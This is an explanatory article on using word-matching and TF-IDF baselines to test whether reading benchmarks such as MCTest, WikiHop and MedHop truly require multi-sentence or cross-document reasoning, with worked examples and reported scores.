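# Using simple word-matching and feature-based baselines to test whether reading benchmarks require cross-document reasoning

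## What the test is and why a simple system can serve as one

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a collection of questions that researchers use to measure how well a computer system can find answers in text. Each item consists of a question and one or more passages. In many benchmarks, the system chooses from a list of candidate answers, which contains the right answer and several wrong ones (distractors). In others, it marks the answer in the passage. The system's score is usually its accuracy, the percentage of questions it gets right.

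Some benchmarks come with the further claim that their questions require cross-document reasoning, which means combining facts from different documents when no single document is enough to give the answer. If the claim is true, a system that cannot combine documents should do no better than guessing, so running such a system tests the claim. The system can be as simple as keyword matching of a kind that dates from the 1970s, or a table of the most common answers in the training questions. Researchers call a simple system like this a baseline because they compare other scores with its score.

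### An example with three documents

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, introduced WikiHop, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles, each designed to require several documents to answer. In their opening example, the system must name the country where the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are located, and the candidates include Iran, India, Pakistan and Somalia. The article on the gardens says they are in Mumbai and overlook the Arabian Sea, but doesn't name a country. The article on Mumbai describes it as the most populous city in India. A third article, on the Arabian Sea, lists the countries around it, including all four of these candidates.

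A system is meant to find that the gardens are in Mumbai, and then that Mumbai is in India. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because it is meant to be answered through a chain of two or more facts, each leading to the next. The Arabian Sea article makes the chain harder to avoid, since a system that only looks for the name of a country will find four.

A powerful reading model might reach the answer "India" by following the chain, using a stored fact, or picking up a hint in the list of candidates, and its accuracy score does not distinguish these cases. A system that already stores Mumbai's location needs none of the three articles, and Welbl and colleagues themselves say that the gardens article is insufficient only for a reader without background knowledge.

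### The logic of the test

A baseline is useful as a test when it cannot do the reasoning the benchmark is meant to require. The first step is to choose a system that, by design, cannot combine facts from different documents. A program that scores each article separately and answers from the best one cannot use "Mumbai" from the first article when it scores the second. A program that counts how often each candidate answer occurs across all the articles cannot combine facts either, because counting mentions does not link one fact to another.

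The second step is to measure this system on the same questions, with the same scoring, as everything else. The third is to set its score beside three other figures:

- Chance is the accuracy of picking a candidate at random, which is 25% where there are four. A baseline that stays well above chance over many questions is using some real information.
- The score of a strong model, minus the baseline's, gives a rough idea of how much the model's extra abilities contributed.
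- The score of people who read the same documents indicates whether the questions have findable answers at all. A benchmark with a faulty answer key would also produce low machine scores, and nobody should mistake that for a demand for reasoning.

If a baseline that cannot combine documents answers a question correctly for a reason other than luck, the question did not require combining them. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, start from an equivalent idea: if a question requires a multi-hop model, looking at the question and each sentence separately should not be enough to find the answer. Luck is hard to rule out on a single question, so in practice the argument applies to the share of questions answered correctly beyond chance.

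The test can only show that a question doesn't require cross-document reasoning. When the baseline fails, the question may require several documents, or it may just require a better reader of one document.

Chen and Durrett trained a small neural network on WikiHop that received the question and the candidate answers but none of the documents. It picked the right answer 59.7% of the time. They compared it with three published systems that did read the documents, the best of which scored 64.8%. That system may still have reasoned across documents, since the two may have succeeded on different questions. But a score in the low sixties is weak evidence of such reasoning on its own, because a system that read no documents came within about five points of the best of the three.

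### Shortcuts and dataset artifacts

A system that answers questions without seeing the documents must be using some other route to the answer, generally called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. For reading benchmarks, it is more useful to define a shortcut slightly more narrowly, as a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning the question's designers intended. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three shortcuts that current language models can take on multi-hop questions. A model may recall the answer from its training, find it in evidence that the benchmark's makers did not mark as part of the reasoning chain, or exploit a surface cue.

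*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions are mostly meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. The question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. One paragraph connects the reserve with bonobos, and another gives the bonobo's former name, the pygmy chimpanzee, so together they form a valid two-step chain. But only one of the ten paragraphs the system receives is about an animal, so a reader can take the former name from that paragraph and ignore the reserve.

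Min and colleagues conclude that the need for multi-hop reasoning depends on both the question and the supplied texts. This seems right, and it means that we can't tell whether a question needs more than one step just from how it was composed. A question about a renamed animal, for example, may need both steps if a few more of the ten paragraphs describe renamed animals.

A dataset artifact is a pattern that gives answers away because of how the dataset was built. Welbl and colleagues found one in their own dataset, where they had gathered the documents for each question by following links between articles. When the article on London was among the documents, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom, whatever the question was about. They then filtered the dataset to weaken such patterns.

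The two terms overlap, but an artifact is a property of the data and a shortcut is something a system does. The London pattern recurs across many questions, so a system can learn it from the training examples and use it as a shortcut. The lone animal paragraph is closer to an accident of one item. Remembering that Mumbai is in India is also a shortcut, though it doesn't exploit a flaw in how the dataset was built. Simple baselines help tell these cases apart because each uses only a few kinds of information. If a system that sees only the document titles does well, the leak is probably in the titles.

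### TF-IDF

A lexical baseline uses only which words the question, the candidate answers and the text share, and where they stand. Many lexical baselines rest on TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a matching score that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The rarity part goes back to a measure that Karen Spärck Jones proposed in 1972. Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, describes the intuition behind it: a query word that occurs in many documents does little to tell them apart, and should count for less. If a collection has N documents and the word t occurs in n of them, then

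idf(t) = log(N / n)

A word that occurs in every document gets log 1, which is zero. In the standard textbook form, as in Cambridge University Press' *Tf-idf weighting* (2008), one multiplies this by tf(t, d), the number of times the word t occurs in document d. The score of a document for a query q is then the sum over the query's words:

Score(q, d) = Σ tf(t, d) × idf(t), summed over all words t in q

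The logarithm has a partial justification. The fraction n/N estimates the probability that a random document contains the word. If words occurred independently, the probability that a document contains several of them would be the product of their individual probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Words do not occur independently, as Robertson acknowledges, but the assumption at least gives a reason to add the weights. The base of the logarithm does not affect the ranking.

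The example calculation uses the three short texts about the gardens, Mumbai and the Arabian Sea, so N is 3. Logarithms are natural. The query is "Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country". Keyword systems usually drop words like "of", and "country" occurs in none of the texts, which leaves "Hanging", "Gardens" and "Mumbai". The table also includes two of the candidates.

| Word | Texts containing it | idf | Count: gardens | Count: Mumbai | Count: Arabian Sea |
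|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hanging | 1 | 1.099 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gardens | 1 | 1.099 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mumbai | 2 | 0.405 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| India | 2 | 0.405 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Iran | 1 | 1.099 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the query alone, the gardens text scores 4 × 1.099 + 0.405 = 4.80, the Mumbai text 0.405 and the Arabian Sea text zero. To choose an answer, one can add each candidate to the query in turn and pick the candidate that produces the highest score in any single document. This method fails here because the gardens text has the highest score, 4.80, whichever candidate is added. It contains none of the candidates, so they all tie.

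If the designer changes the rule to consider only texts that contain the candidate, India scores 0.81, from the Mumbai text, and Iran scores 1.10, from the Arabian Sea text. The system gets the question wrong only because "Iran" is the rarer word. If the designer also drops the rarity weights and counts matching words, India wins two to one using the Mumbai text alone. The question already gives the first step of the reasoning, because the name of the gardens contains the name of the city.

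Three texts are far too few for TF-IDF to work as intended, and nothing general follows from which matcher does better here. But the example shows why one matcher's failure on a question isn't enough to conclude that the question requires combining documents. A slightly different matcher that also can't combine documents may find the answer.

### Combining sentences and combining documents

Combining sentences within a text and combining information across texts are different abilities, but people often call questions that need either one "multi-hop". Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) tested the first ability in *MCTest*, using short stories that a seven-year-old could understand, each followed by four questions with four candidate answers. They asked the story writers to make at least two of the four questions depend on several sentences, so that word matching alone would be unlikely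 to solve the whole task.

One MCTest story is about a badly behaved turtle called James, who eats two jars of pudding in a grocery store. In the next sentence he walks to a fast food restaurant. To say where James went after the grocery store, a reader must link the two sentences by working out that "he" is still James and that "then" refers to the visit just described. But the story is a single text by one author, told in order, so MCTest scores can't directly measure cross-document reasoning. The benchmark is relevant here because it was published with simple lexical baselines, and because the logic of the test is the same for sentences as for documents.

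Welbl and colleagues built WikiHop to test reasoning across documents. The system receives a set of articles in random order, with no information about how they are linked. It has to recognize, for example, that a city mentioned in one article is the subject of another, and decide which articles matter, since some lead only to wrong candidate answers.

Difficulty and the need for several documents are separate properties, and a benchmark can have either without the other. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) presents a benchmark of questions over document collections. It includes 186 multi-hop questions whose evidence lies on different pages of the same document and 186 whose evidence lies in different documents. Accuracy was higher on the cross-document questions. The paper suggests this may be because they were often explicit comparisons, such as which of two events came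 first, which made it clearer what to look for.

### The main kinds of baseline

Researchers have used five broad families of baseline for this purpose, which differ in what the system may look at.

Lexical baselines match words. Some do this within a sliding window, a fixed-length stretch that moves along a passage. Others search each document with TF-IDF or BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF that limits the effect of repeated words and long documents. Feature-based rankers are trained models that order the candidate answers by hand-designed features, such as how often a candidate occurs, how early it appears, and how close it is to the question's words. Frequency and document-cue baselines choose the candidate that was most often correct in the training data for that type of question or when a particular document was present. No-context baselines are given the question and the candidates but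 none of the documents. Restricted readers are trained reading models, some quite powerful, that must score each sentence or paragraph separately and so cannot combine them.

Evidence deletion is a related check that uses a full-strength model instead of a weak system. The experimenter removes a document or fact that the question is supposed to require and sees whether the model still answers correctly.

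## Matching words in a moving window: MCTest

Researchers tried word matching on reading tests well before MCTest. *Deep Read* (Hirschman, Light and colleagues, 1999) described a system that answered questions about short, news-like stories for children in grades three to six. The system turned the question and each sentence of the story into a bag of words, a set of words without order or grammar, and returned the sentence that shared the most words with the question. If sentences tied, it chose the one that matched on longer words, and if they still tied, the earlier one.

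One of the stories tells how Thomas Jefferson helped restart the Library of Congress by giving it 6,457 of his books. The question is "Who gave books to the new library?", and the sentence about Jefferson shares only the word "books" with it. Reducing words to their stems adds a second match, because "gave" and "giving" both become "give". A program that recognizes names adds a third by matching "who" to Thomas Jefferson, a person. With aids like these, the system picked a sentence containing the answer 30–40% of the time, compared with 4–5% for a random choice. "Why" questions were the hardest, at around 20%. In a preliminary trial on a small multiple-choice test, the researchers joined each candidate answer to the question, chose the combination that best matched a sentence, and got 45% right.

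The MCTest baseline also joins each candidate to the question and looks for the best match, but it ignores where sentences begin and end.

### The stories and the rules for the questions

Richardson and colleagues collected 660 stories through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid workers $2.50 for a story of roughly 150 to 300 words and four questions about it. The stories had to be fictional so that a system could not find the answers elsewhere.

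The stories form two sets, MC160 and the larger MC500. The researchers corrected MC160 by hand. For MC500, they screened the writers with a grammar test and had ten other workers answer each story's questions. After the researchers dropped the few careless raters, the rest answered 97.7% of the questions correctly on the final version of MC160 and 96.9% on that of MC500, so people can answer nearly all the questions.

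The writers marked each question as needing one sentence or several. The form accepted a story only if at least two of its four questions were marked as needing several, but it did not check whether the marks were right.

MC500 also required that either the right answer did not appear in the story or at least two of the wrong answers appeared as well. Without this rule, a question such as "What is the name of the dog?" is trivial if only one of the four names occurs in the story. The form checked the rule automatically, counting an answer as present if about half of its content words appeared in the story, but writers could override the check.

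### The two algorithms

The baseline computes two scores for each candidate answer and subtracts the second from the first. The first comes from a sliding window. Let C(w) be the number of times the word w occurs in the story. Each word then gets the weight

IC(w) = log(1 + 1/C(w))

With natural logarithms, a word's weight is 0.693 if it occurs once in the story, 0.405 if it occurs twice, and 0.095 if it occurs ten times. This weighting resembles TF-IDF, but the counts come from a single story instead of a collection of documents.

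For candidate i, the program puts the words of the question and the words of the candidate into one set, Sᵢ. The window is as many words long as there are different words in Sᵢ. The program moves it along the story one word at a time, adds up the weights of the words in the window that belong to Sᵢ, and keeps the highest total:

swᵢ = max over all window positions of Σ IC(w), summed over the words w in the window that belong to Sᵢ

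Questions in MCTest average about eight words and answers three or four, so a typical window is around eleven words long. It often covers the end of one sentence and the beginning of the next.

The second score measures how close the candidate's words are to the question's words. Here the program first removes stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". (The sliding window keeps them and relies on their low weights.) It then takes the question words that occur in the story, and the candidate's words that occur in the story but not in the question. If either group is empty, the distance score dᵢ is 1. Otherwise, for a story of |P| words,

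dᵢ = (smallest distance between a question word and a candidate word) / (|P| − 1)

where neighbouring words are a distance of 1 apart. The program picks the candidate with the highest value of swᵢ − dᵢ and flips a coin to break ties. Richardson and colleagues added the distance score because a short window misses connections between words that are far apart. It also gives the full penalty of 1 to any candidate whose content words are all missing from the story.

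### A worked example

Take this invented story of 20 words:

"Ana gave Ben a kite. He lost it in the woods. Cora found the kite and gave it to Dev."

The question is "Who lost the kite?" and the candidates are Ana, Ben, Cora and Dev. A reader needs the first two sentences, because the second refers to Ben only as "he" and to the kite only as "it".

"Gave", "kite", "it" and "the" occur twice, so each has a weight of 0.405. Every other word has a weight of 0.693. The question has four different words and each candidate adds one, so the window is five words long. For Ben, the best window is "Ben a kite. He lost", which contains "Ben", "kite" and "lost" and scores 1.792 (0.693 + 0.405 + 0.693, added before rounding). For Cora, the best window is "Cora found the kite and", which scores 1.504. The best windows for Ana and Dev score 1.099.

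For the distance score, removing stop words from the question leaves "lost" and "kite". "Ben" is two words from the nearest "kite", and |P| − 1 is 19, so Ben's distance score is 2/19.

| Candidate | Sliding window | Distance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.099 | 4/19 = 0.211 | 0.89 |
| Ben | 1.792 | 2/19 = 0.105 | 1.69 |
| Cora | 1.504 | 3/19 = 0.158 | 1.35 |
| Dev | 1.099 | 5/19 = 0.263 | 0.84 |

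The program correctly picks Ben without working out who "he" is. It succeeds because the two sentences are adjacent and Ben's name happens to be near the word "lost".

Now suppose the question is "Who has the kite now?" The last sentence alone gives the answer, Dev. But the best six-word window for Cora, "the woods. Cora found the kite", scores 1.910, while Dev gets 1.216. The distance scores don't change the order, so the program wrongly picks Cora, even though it correctly answered the question that needs two sentences.

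The example also shows that a right answer from this baseline doesn't prove that one sentence was enough, since the window can cover two. The answer only shows that the program could find it without working out how the sentences were connected.

### What the baseline scored

The combined baseline got these percentages right, with the questions divided by the writers' own marks:

| Questions | One sentence | Several sentences | All |
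|---|---|---|---|
| MC160, training and development (400) | 68.11 | 67.44 | 67.75 |
| MC160, test (240) | 75.89 | 57.81 | 66.25 |
| MC500, training and development (1,400) | 61.77 | 55.28 | 58.21 |
| MC500, test (600) | 57.35 | 56.10 | 56.67 |

Random guessing would score 25%. The distance score helped considerably, since the sliding window alone got only 55.83% on the MC160 test set and 51.50% on MC500's. Richardson and colleagues also tried a much more elaborate program, which tested whether a statement built from the question and a candidate answer followed from the story. It scored 59.79% and 53.52%, worse than the sliding window and distance score combined.

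On the test sets, the baseline scored 18 points lower on questions marked as needing several sentences than on the other questions in MC160, and about one point lower in MC500. But the 18-point gap has a standard error of about six points, because the MC160 test set has only 112 questions of one kind and 128 of the other. On the other 400 MC160 questions the gap was less than one point, although the researchers had used those questions to tune the baseline.

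Pooling all the questions in each set gives more stable estimates. On MC160, the baseline correctly answered about 71% of the single-sentence questions and 64% of those that were supposed to need several sentences. On MC500, it answered 60% and 56%. The gap is about seven points on MC160 and five on MC500, and in both sets word matching answered more than half of the multi-sentence questions. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, for which there is a standard correction, but guessing can't account for most of them.

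### Why the gap is small

The marks may be wrong. The writers had a reason to mark too many questions as needing several sentences, since the form would reject their work if they marked too few. The MC500 writers also had less guidance, because the researchers had removed the sample story that the MC160 writers saw.

Evidence suggests that the writers' marks are mostly sound. In *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension*, Sugawara, Yokono and Aizawa had annotators list the skills needed for 320 MCTest questions, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or which event caused another. Only 11 questions were marked by their writers as needing several sentences but, according to the annotators, needed no skill that links separate statements. This check was lenient because it did not count questions marked as needing one sentence that actually needed several.

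The second piece of evidence comes from *Unsupervised Multiple Choices Question Answering* (Liu and Lee, 2020). They trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, to mark answers in passages from another benchmark, SQuAD. They then had it mark an answer in each MC500 story and chose the candidate with the most similar spelling. This method got 80.9% of the single-sentence test questions right, but only 49.8% of the others. This 31-point gap would be very unlikely if the writers had labeled the questions carelessly. The labels seem to reflect a real difference between the questions, but that difference has little effect on the sliding window's accuracy.

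Part of the reason may be that many single-sentence questions aren't simple either. Sugawara and colleagues found that 89.7% of their questions needed at least one skill for linking clauses, sometimes within the same sentence. In one story, Sally's favorite activity is walking in the woods "because she enjoyed nature", and the question is why she likes walking there. The question's writer correctly marked it as needing one sentence, but the reader must still connect "she" with Sally, recognize a cause and treat "enjoyed" as "likes". When Sugawara and colleagues sorted the questions by number of skills instead of sentences, the baseline's accuracy fell steadily but slowly, from 57.6% with no skills to 46.2% with four.

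A question can also need several sentences and still be answered by word matching, like the question about the lost kite. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) examined 30 MCTest questions from a subset they had selected as hard. They judged that 73.3% needed several sentences or clauses and that 46.7% required no skill beyond word matching. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the questions must be in both groups.

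*A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test* (Smith, Greco and colleagues, 2015) argues that MC500's rule about wrong answers helps explain its lower overall scores. The rule may also have slightly narrowed the gap between single-sentence and multi-sentence scores. Questions that a program can answer by checking which candidate occurs in the story are probably mostly simple ones about a single sentence, so removing them should lower the single-sentence score more. The single-sentence score is about eleven points lower on MC500 than on MC160, and the multi-sentence score is about eight points lower. The difference between these drops fits the explanation but is too small to confirm it.

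### The revised scores

The benchmark's official results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, lists higher scores for the same baseline, 68.02% on the MC160 test set and 59.93% on MC500. The scores changed for three reasons. Richardson's team replaced coin flips with partial credit, so a three-way tie that includes the right answer earns a third of a point. After tuning on the development questions, they raised the weight used to combine the two scores from 1 to 10 for MC160 and to 11 for MC500. They also corrected the distance formula, which should average the distances from each question word to the nearest candidate word, whereas the published formula used the smallest.

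In the example, "Ben" is four words from "lost" and two from "kite", so his corrected distance score is 3/19. Dev's score rises from 5/19 to 9/19 because "lost" is far from his name, and Ben is still the selected answer.

These changes moved the MC500 score by about three points, and other people's versions of the baseline differ by more. Liu and Lee's reimplementation of the sliding window, without the distance score, got 42.8% on the MC500 test set. The original paper reported 51.50% for the window alone, and the official page lists 54.28%. Someone who relied on the lowest of these scores would think word matching solves many fewer MCTest questions than it does.

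### A stronger word matcher

Smith and colleagues kept the general method but changed the window. Their program scans the story once for each window size from two to 30 words and adds up the scores. It also adds the number of matches in the whole story and keeps the distance score. Both tightly clustered matches and matches spread across a paragraph can therefore raise a candidate answer's score.

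They then added language rules. The most useful was coreference resolution, working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. The program replaces "he" with the name it stands for, scores the story again and adds the result to the first score. This helped with "who", "which" and "where" questions but not consistently with "why" questions, so the program applies it selectively. A second rule handles questions such as "What did James not eat for dinner?" by reversing the word scores, so that a candidate with more matches ranks lower. The program also reduces words to their stems.

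On the training and development questions, the varied windows raised accuracy from 69.43% to 72.65% on MC160, but only from 63.01% to 63.57% on MC500. Coreference added 2.38 points on MC160 and 1.36 on MC500, and the negation rule added less than one point on either set. On the test sets, the complete program reached 72.19% on MC160 and 62.67% on MC500, about four and three points above the revised baseline. Adding the scores of the program that judges whether a statement follows from the story raised accuracy to 74.27% and 65.96%.

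Coreference resolution makes this program less suitable as a test of whether questions need several sentences, because replacing "he" with "Ben" carries a fact from one sentence into another. But the small effect of coreference resolution suggests that the word matcher got few questions wrong solely because of an unresolved pronoun. Among the 320 questions that Sugawara and colleagues labelled by skill, 47 needed only coreference. The original baseline answered 59.6% of these correctly and Smith's program 66.0%. On the 20 questions that needed only common sense, both got 60.0%.

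The combined system still failed often on some kinds of question. In the MC500 test set, it correctly answered 34.48% of the 29 negated questions, 48.26% of the 43 involving numbers and 53.38% of the 37 with quantifiers, words such as "all" or "some". Many of the number questions required counting characters or objects, and one required calculating a probability. Questions about the story as a whole, such as where it is set, were also difficult because the answer may not be near any of the question's words. "Why" questions, the hardest kind for Deep Read, were among the easiest for this system, at 80.65%. Accuracy on them dropped without the statement-judging program.

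Most of these failures have little to do with how many sentences a question needs. A word matcher can fail on a negated question about a single sentence, and may still correctly answer a question about two adjacent sentences.

### The same baseline on RACE and DREAM

Later benchmarks used the sliding window as a baseline. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains nearly 98,000 questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. *DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) contains about 10,000 questions on dialogues, also from English exams for Chinese learners, with three candidate answers each. Both teams had people judge what share of a sample of questions needed several sentences to answer, so we can compare those shares with the sliding window's scores.

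| Benchmark | Chance | Sliding window alone | Points above chance | Questions needing several sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest (MC500 test) | 25.0 | 51.5 | 26.5 | 55% |
| DREAM | 33.4 | 42.5 | 9.1 | 85% |
| RACE | 24.9 | 32.2 | 7.3 | 26% |

RACE is the hardest of the three for the baseline, but it would be the easiest if the score depended mainly on how many questions need several sentences. Lai and colleagues conclude from the comparison with MCTest that RACE requires more reasoning, but a low word-matching score alone can't establish that.

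Wording is a likelier explanation for much of the difference. The exam writers could phrase RACE answers in any words, and only 15.8% of the sampled questions match the words of the passage directly. Another 19.2% paraphrase a single sentence, which is enough to make a word matcher fail even though the question doesn't require combining sentences. The window did better on the word-matching questions than on those that needed paraphrase or reasoning. It also did better on the middle-school exams (37.3%), where word-matching questions are more common, than on the high-school exams (30.4%).

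Word matching faces a similar obstacle in DREAM, where about 84% of right answers don't appear word for word in the dialogue. For 54.5% of the development questions, at least one wrong answer resembles the dialogue more closely than the right one does. A program that favors resemblance will often choose the wrong answer on these questions, whether they require one sentence or several.

The baseline was more useful on DREAM as a check on other systems. With the distance score, it reached 44.6%, while the best of three neural readers without large-scale pretraining reached 45.5%. Sun and colleagues concluded that those readers were mostly using surface information too. The close scores don't prove this, but they give little reason to think the readers understood the dialogues. A language model pretrained on thousands of books scored 55.5%, and people scored 95.5%.

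### MCTest today

Leading systems no longer compete on MCTest. The newest system on the *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)* results page dates from 2016 and has the best MC500 score listed, 71.00%. The list ends before large language models, so it doesn't show what current systems can do. MCTest has only 2,640 questions, very few for training a neural network, and its answers have been free to download since 2013, so current models may have been trained on them.

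Newer benchmarks separate the skills that MCTest mixed together. On *MRCEval* (2025), a reading benchmark, language models did well at finding stated facts about people and things but worse on relations and events. Mistral-large, for example, scored 82.5% on such facts, 39.0% on relations and 46.4% on events.

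## Searching each document separately: WikiHop and MedHop

WikiHop and a smaller dataset called MedHop, unlike MCTest, are designed to spread the evidence over separate documents. Welbl and colleagues generated both datasets automatically, then tried to answer the questions with a keyword search that scores each document on its own.

### How WikiHop turns facts into questions

The questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India). Removing the object leaves the question (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?), and the removed object is the right answer.

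An earlier dataset, WikiReading, paired each Wikidata fact with the Wikipedia article about its subject. In 54.4% of its examples, the article does not state the answer explicitly. Welbl and colleagues kept only such examples and looked for the answer in nearby articles.

Their program starts from the subject's article and follows links to other articles, using only the first paragraph of each. Each chain has at most three documents. Along the way, the program looks for names of the right type. For a "country" question, these are names that answer some other country question. Every name of the right type that it reaches becomes a candidate answer, and every document on the way to one joins the set the system receives. If the program never reaches the right answer, it discards the question. It also leaves out any other name that Wikidata lists as a true answer, so only one candidate counts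 as correct.

This method supplies the distractors as well as the evidence, which is how the Mumbai question came to include Iran, Pakistan and Somalia.

Welbl and colleagues also dropped the roughly 1% of questions with more than 64 documents or 100 candidates. The questions left after all filtering cover 277 relations. The most common are the kind of thing the subject is (10.7%), the administrative area it is in (9.5%) and a person's occupation (7.3%).

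### How MedHop uses drugs and proteins

MedHop has only one relation, "interacts with", which connects pairs of drugs. The facts come from DrugBank, a drug database, and the documents are abstracts of biomedical papers from the MEDLINE collection.

The chains link drugs through proteins. In one example, the reader must find the drug that interacts with Leuprolide. One abstract reports that the protein Progonadoliberin-1 blocked an effect of Leuprolide. Another describes the drug Triptorelin as a "superagonist" of the same protein, meaning that Triptorelin acts on it unusually strongly. A reader who combines the two abstracts can infer that Triptorelin probably changes how Leuprolide works. The wrong candidate, Urofollitropin, appears in an abstract with a receptor that the Leuprolide abstract also mentions, but nothing in the text indicates that Urofollitropin interacts with Leuprolide.

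Many abstracts mention the same proteins, so the program needs stricter rules for moving between abstracts. It connects a drug to an abstract only if the abstract also mentions a protein that the drug is known to target. It moves from a protein to an abstract only if the abstract also mentions a second protein known to interact with the first. The program first includes the abstracts that link the question's drug to the right answer. It then adds abstracts for the wrong candidates until there are 64 in total, keeping the number of paths to each candidate equal.

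| | WikiHop | MedHop |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 43,738 | 1,620 |
| Development questions | 5,129 | 342 |
| Test questions | 2,451 | 546 |
| Candidates per question, average (median) | 19.8 (14) | 8.9 (9) |
| Documents per question, average (median) | 13.7 (11) | 36.4 (29) |
| Words per document, average | 100 | 254 |

The averages and medians are for the training questions.

### The baseline step by step

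The baseline uses the first rule tried earlier on the three Mumbai texts. For each candidate, it joins the question and the candidate into a query, scores that query against every document with TF-IDF, and keeps only the highest score. It then chooses the candidate with the highest score. Each query word that a document contains adds to the document's score, but the document does not need to contain them all.

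If q is the question, c a candidate and s one of the documents, the score of a candidate is

score(c) = max over all documents s of TF-IDF(q + c, s)

Welbl and colleagues ran the searches with Whoosh, an open-source search library. In its current code, a word's rarity weight is log(N / (n + 1)) + 1 instead of the usual log(N / n). The program makes no correction for length, so a long document that repeats a word has an advantage.

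Taking the maximum prevents the baseline from combining documents, because each candidate's final score comes from a single document. The other documents affect that score only slightly, by helping to determine how rare each word is.

Adding up the scores from all the documents would pool their evidence, but it has a surprising effect. A TF-IDF score is a sum over words, so we can split the total into two parts:

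Σ TF-IDF(q + c, s) = Σ TF-IDF(q, s) + Σ TF-IDF(c, s), summed over all documents s

The question contributes the same amount to every candidate's score, so it can't affect which one the program chooses. The program would choose the candidate with the largest weighted number of mentions, and would give the same answer to any question about the same documents and candidates. A more careful rule could give extra weight to documents that match the question, but it still would not connect the city named in the gardens article to the separate article about that city, which is the step the chain requires.

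### The Mumbai question again

This rule produced a tie on the three short texts used earlier. A full opening paragraph is longer and often repeats its subject's name, which can change the result.

Suppose there are ten documents. The Mumbai article contains "Mumbai" five times and "India" three times. The gardens article contains "hanging" once, "gardens" three times and "Mumbai" once, and the Arabian Sea article names each country once. Suppose also that "hanging" and "gardens" each occur in only one document, which gives them a weight of 2.6 under Whoosh's formula, and that "Iran" occurs in two documents (weight 2.2), "Mumbai" in three (1.9) and "India" in four (1.7). Finally, suppose the other seven documents score lower.

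| Name in the question | Candidate | Gardens article | Mumbai article | Arabian Sea article | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging Gardens of Mumbai | India | 12.3 | 14.6 | 1.7 | **14.6** |
| Hanging Gardens of Mumbai | Iran | 12.3 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 12.3 |
| Pherozeshah Mehta Gardens | India | 13.0 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 13.0 |
| Pherozeshah Mehta Gardens | Iran | 13.0 | 0 | 2.2 | 13.0 |

With the usual name, the baseline correctly chooses India. The Mumbai article matches both "Mumbai" in the question and the candidate "India", so the baseline doesn't need the location given in the gardens article.

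The gardens are also known as the Pherozeshah Mehta Gardens. If the question uses that name, the Mumbai article no longer matches any word in the question. The gardens article then scores highest for every candidate, so the baseline can only guess. A person would find the question no harder, because the gardens article still says they are in Mumbai.

Real WikiHop questions also contain this kind of overlap. Welbl and colleagues print six examples of document chains that lead to the right answer. In three of them, the last document shares distinctive words with the question. One question asks for the genre of the film *The Big Broadcast of 1937*, and the last document describes *The Big Broadcast of 1938* as a musical film. Another asks who publishes *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, and the last document says that the IEEE Information Theory Society belongs to the Institute of Electrical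 and Electronics Engineers. In the other three chains, the last document shares little or no wording with the question. For example, the chain for a question about the athlete Raik Dittrich's sport ends with a sports club article that doesn't mention him. The six examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind is.

### What the baseline scored

Welbl and colleagues report results for all the test questions and for a smaller, validated set. The validated WikiHop set contains only questions for which at least two of three crowd workers agreed that the answer follows from the documents and that inferring it takes more than one of them. For MedHop, the researchers checked a fifth of the test questions themselves because the work required specialist knowledge.

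| | WikiHop, all | WikiHop, validated | MedHop, all | MedHop, validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 20.4 |
| TF-IDF | 25.6 | 36.7 | 9.0 | 14.3 |

On WikiHop, the baseline was right more than twice as often as random choice. If we assume it guessed whenever it couldn't find the answer, it found the answer to about 16% of all test questions and 28% of the validated ones.

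Oddly, the TF-IDF baseline did better on the validated questions, which people had judged to need several documents. It gained 11 points, more than any of the other six systems Welbl and colleagues tested. Part of the reason must be that the validated set leaves out questions whose answers don't follow from the text, which are hard for any system. But the crowd workers and the baseline also had different tasks. The workers judged what it takes to establish a fact, and an article about the 1938 film doesn't establish the genre of the 1937 one. The baseline only has to rank "musical film" above the other candidates, and a related article may be enough for that.

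WikiHop's construction also puts the baseline at a disadvantage. The subject's own article will often match the question's words best, but Welbl and colleagues removed every question whose answer appears in that article. Wrong candidates can still appear there and score higher because of the match.

The problem is worse in MedHop, because no abstract mentions both drugs of an interacting pair. Suppose each name has a weight of 2. An abstract that mentions the question's drug twice and a wrong candidate once gives that candidate a score of 6, while an abstract that mentions the right answer twice gives it only 4. The highest-scoring candidate therefore tends to be wrong, and Welbl and colleagues attribute the baseline's worse-than-chance result to this lack of shared mentions.

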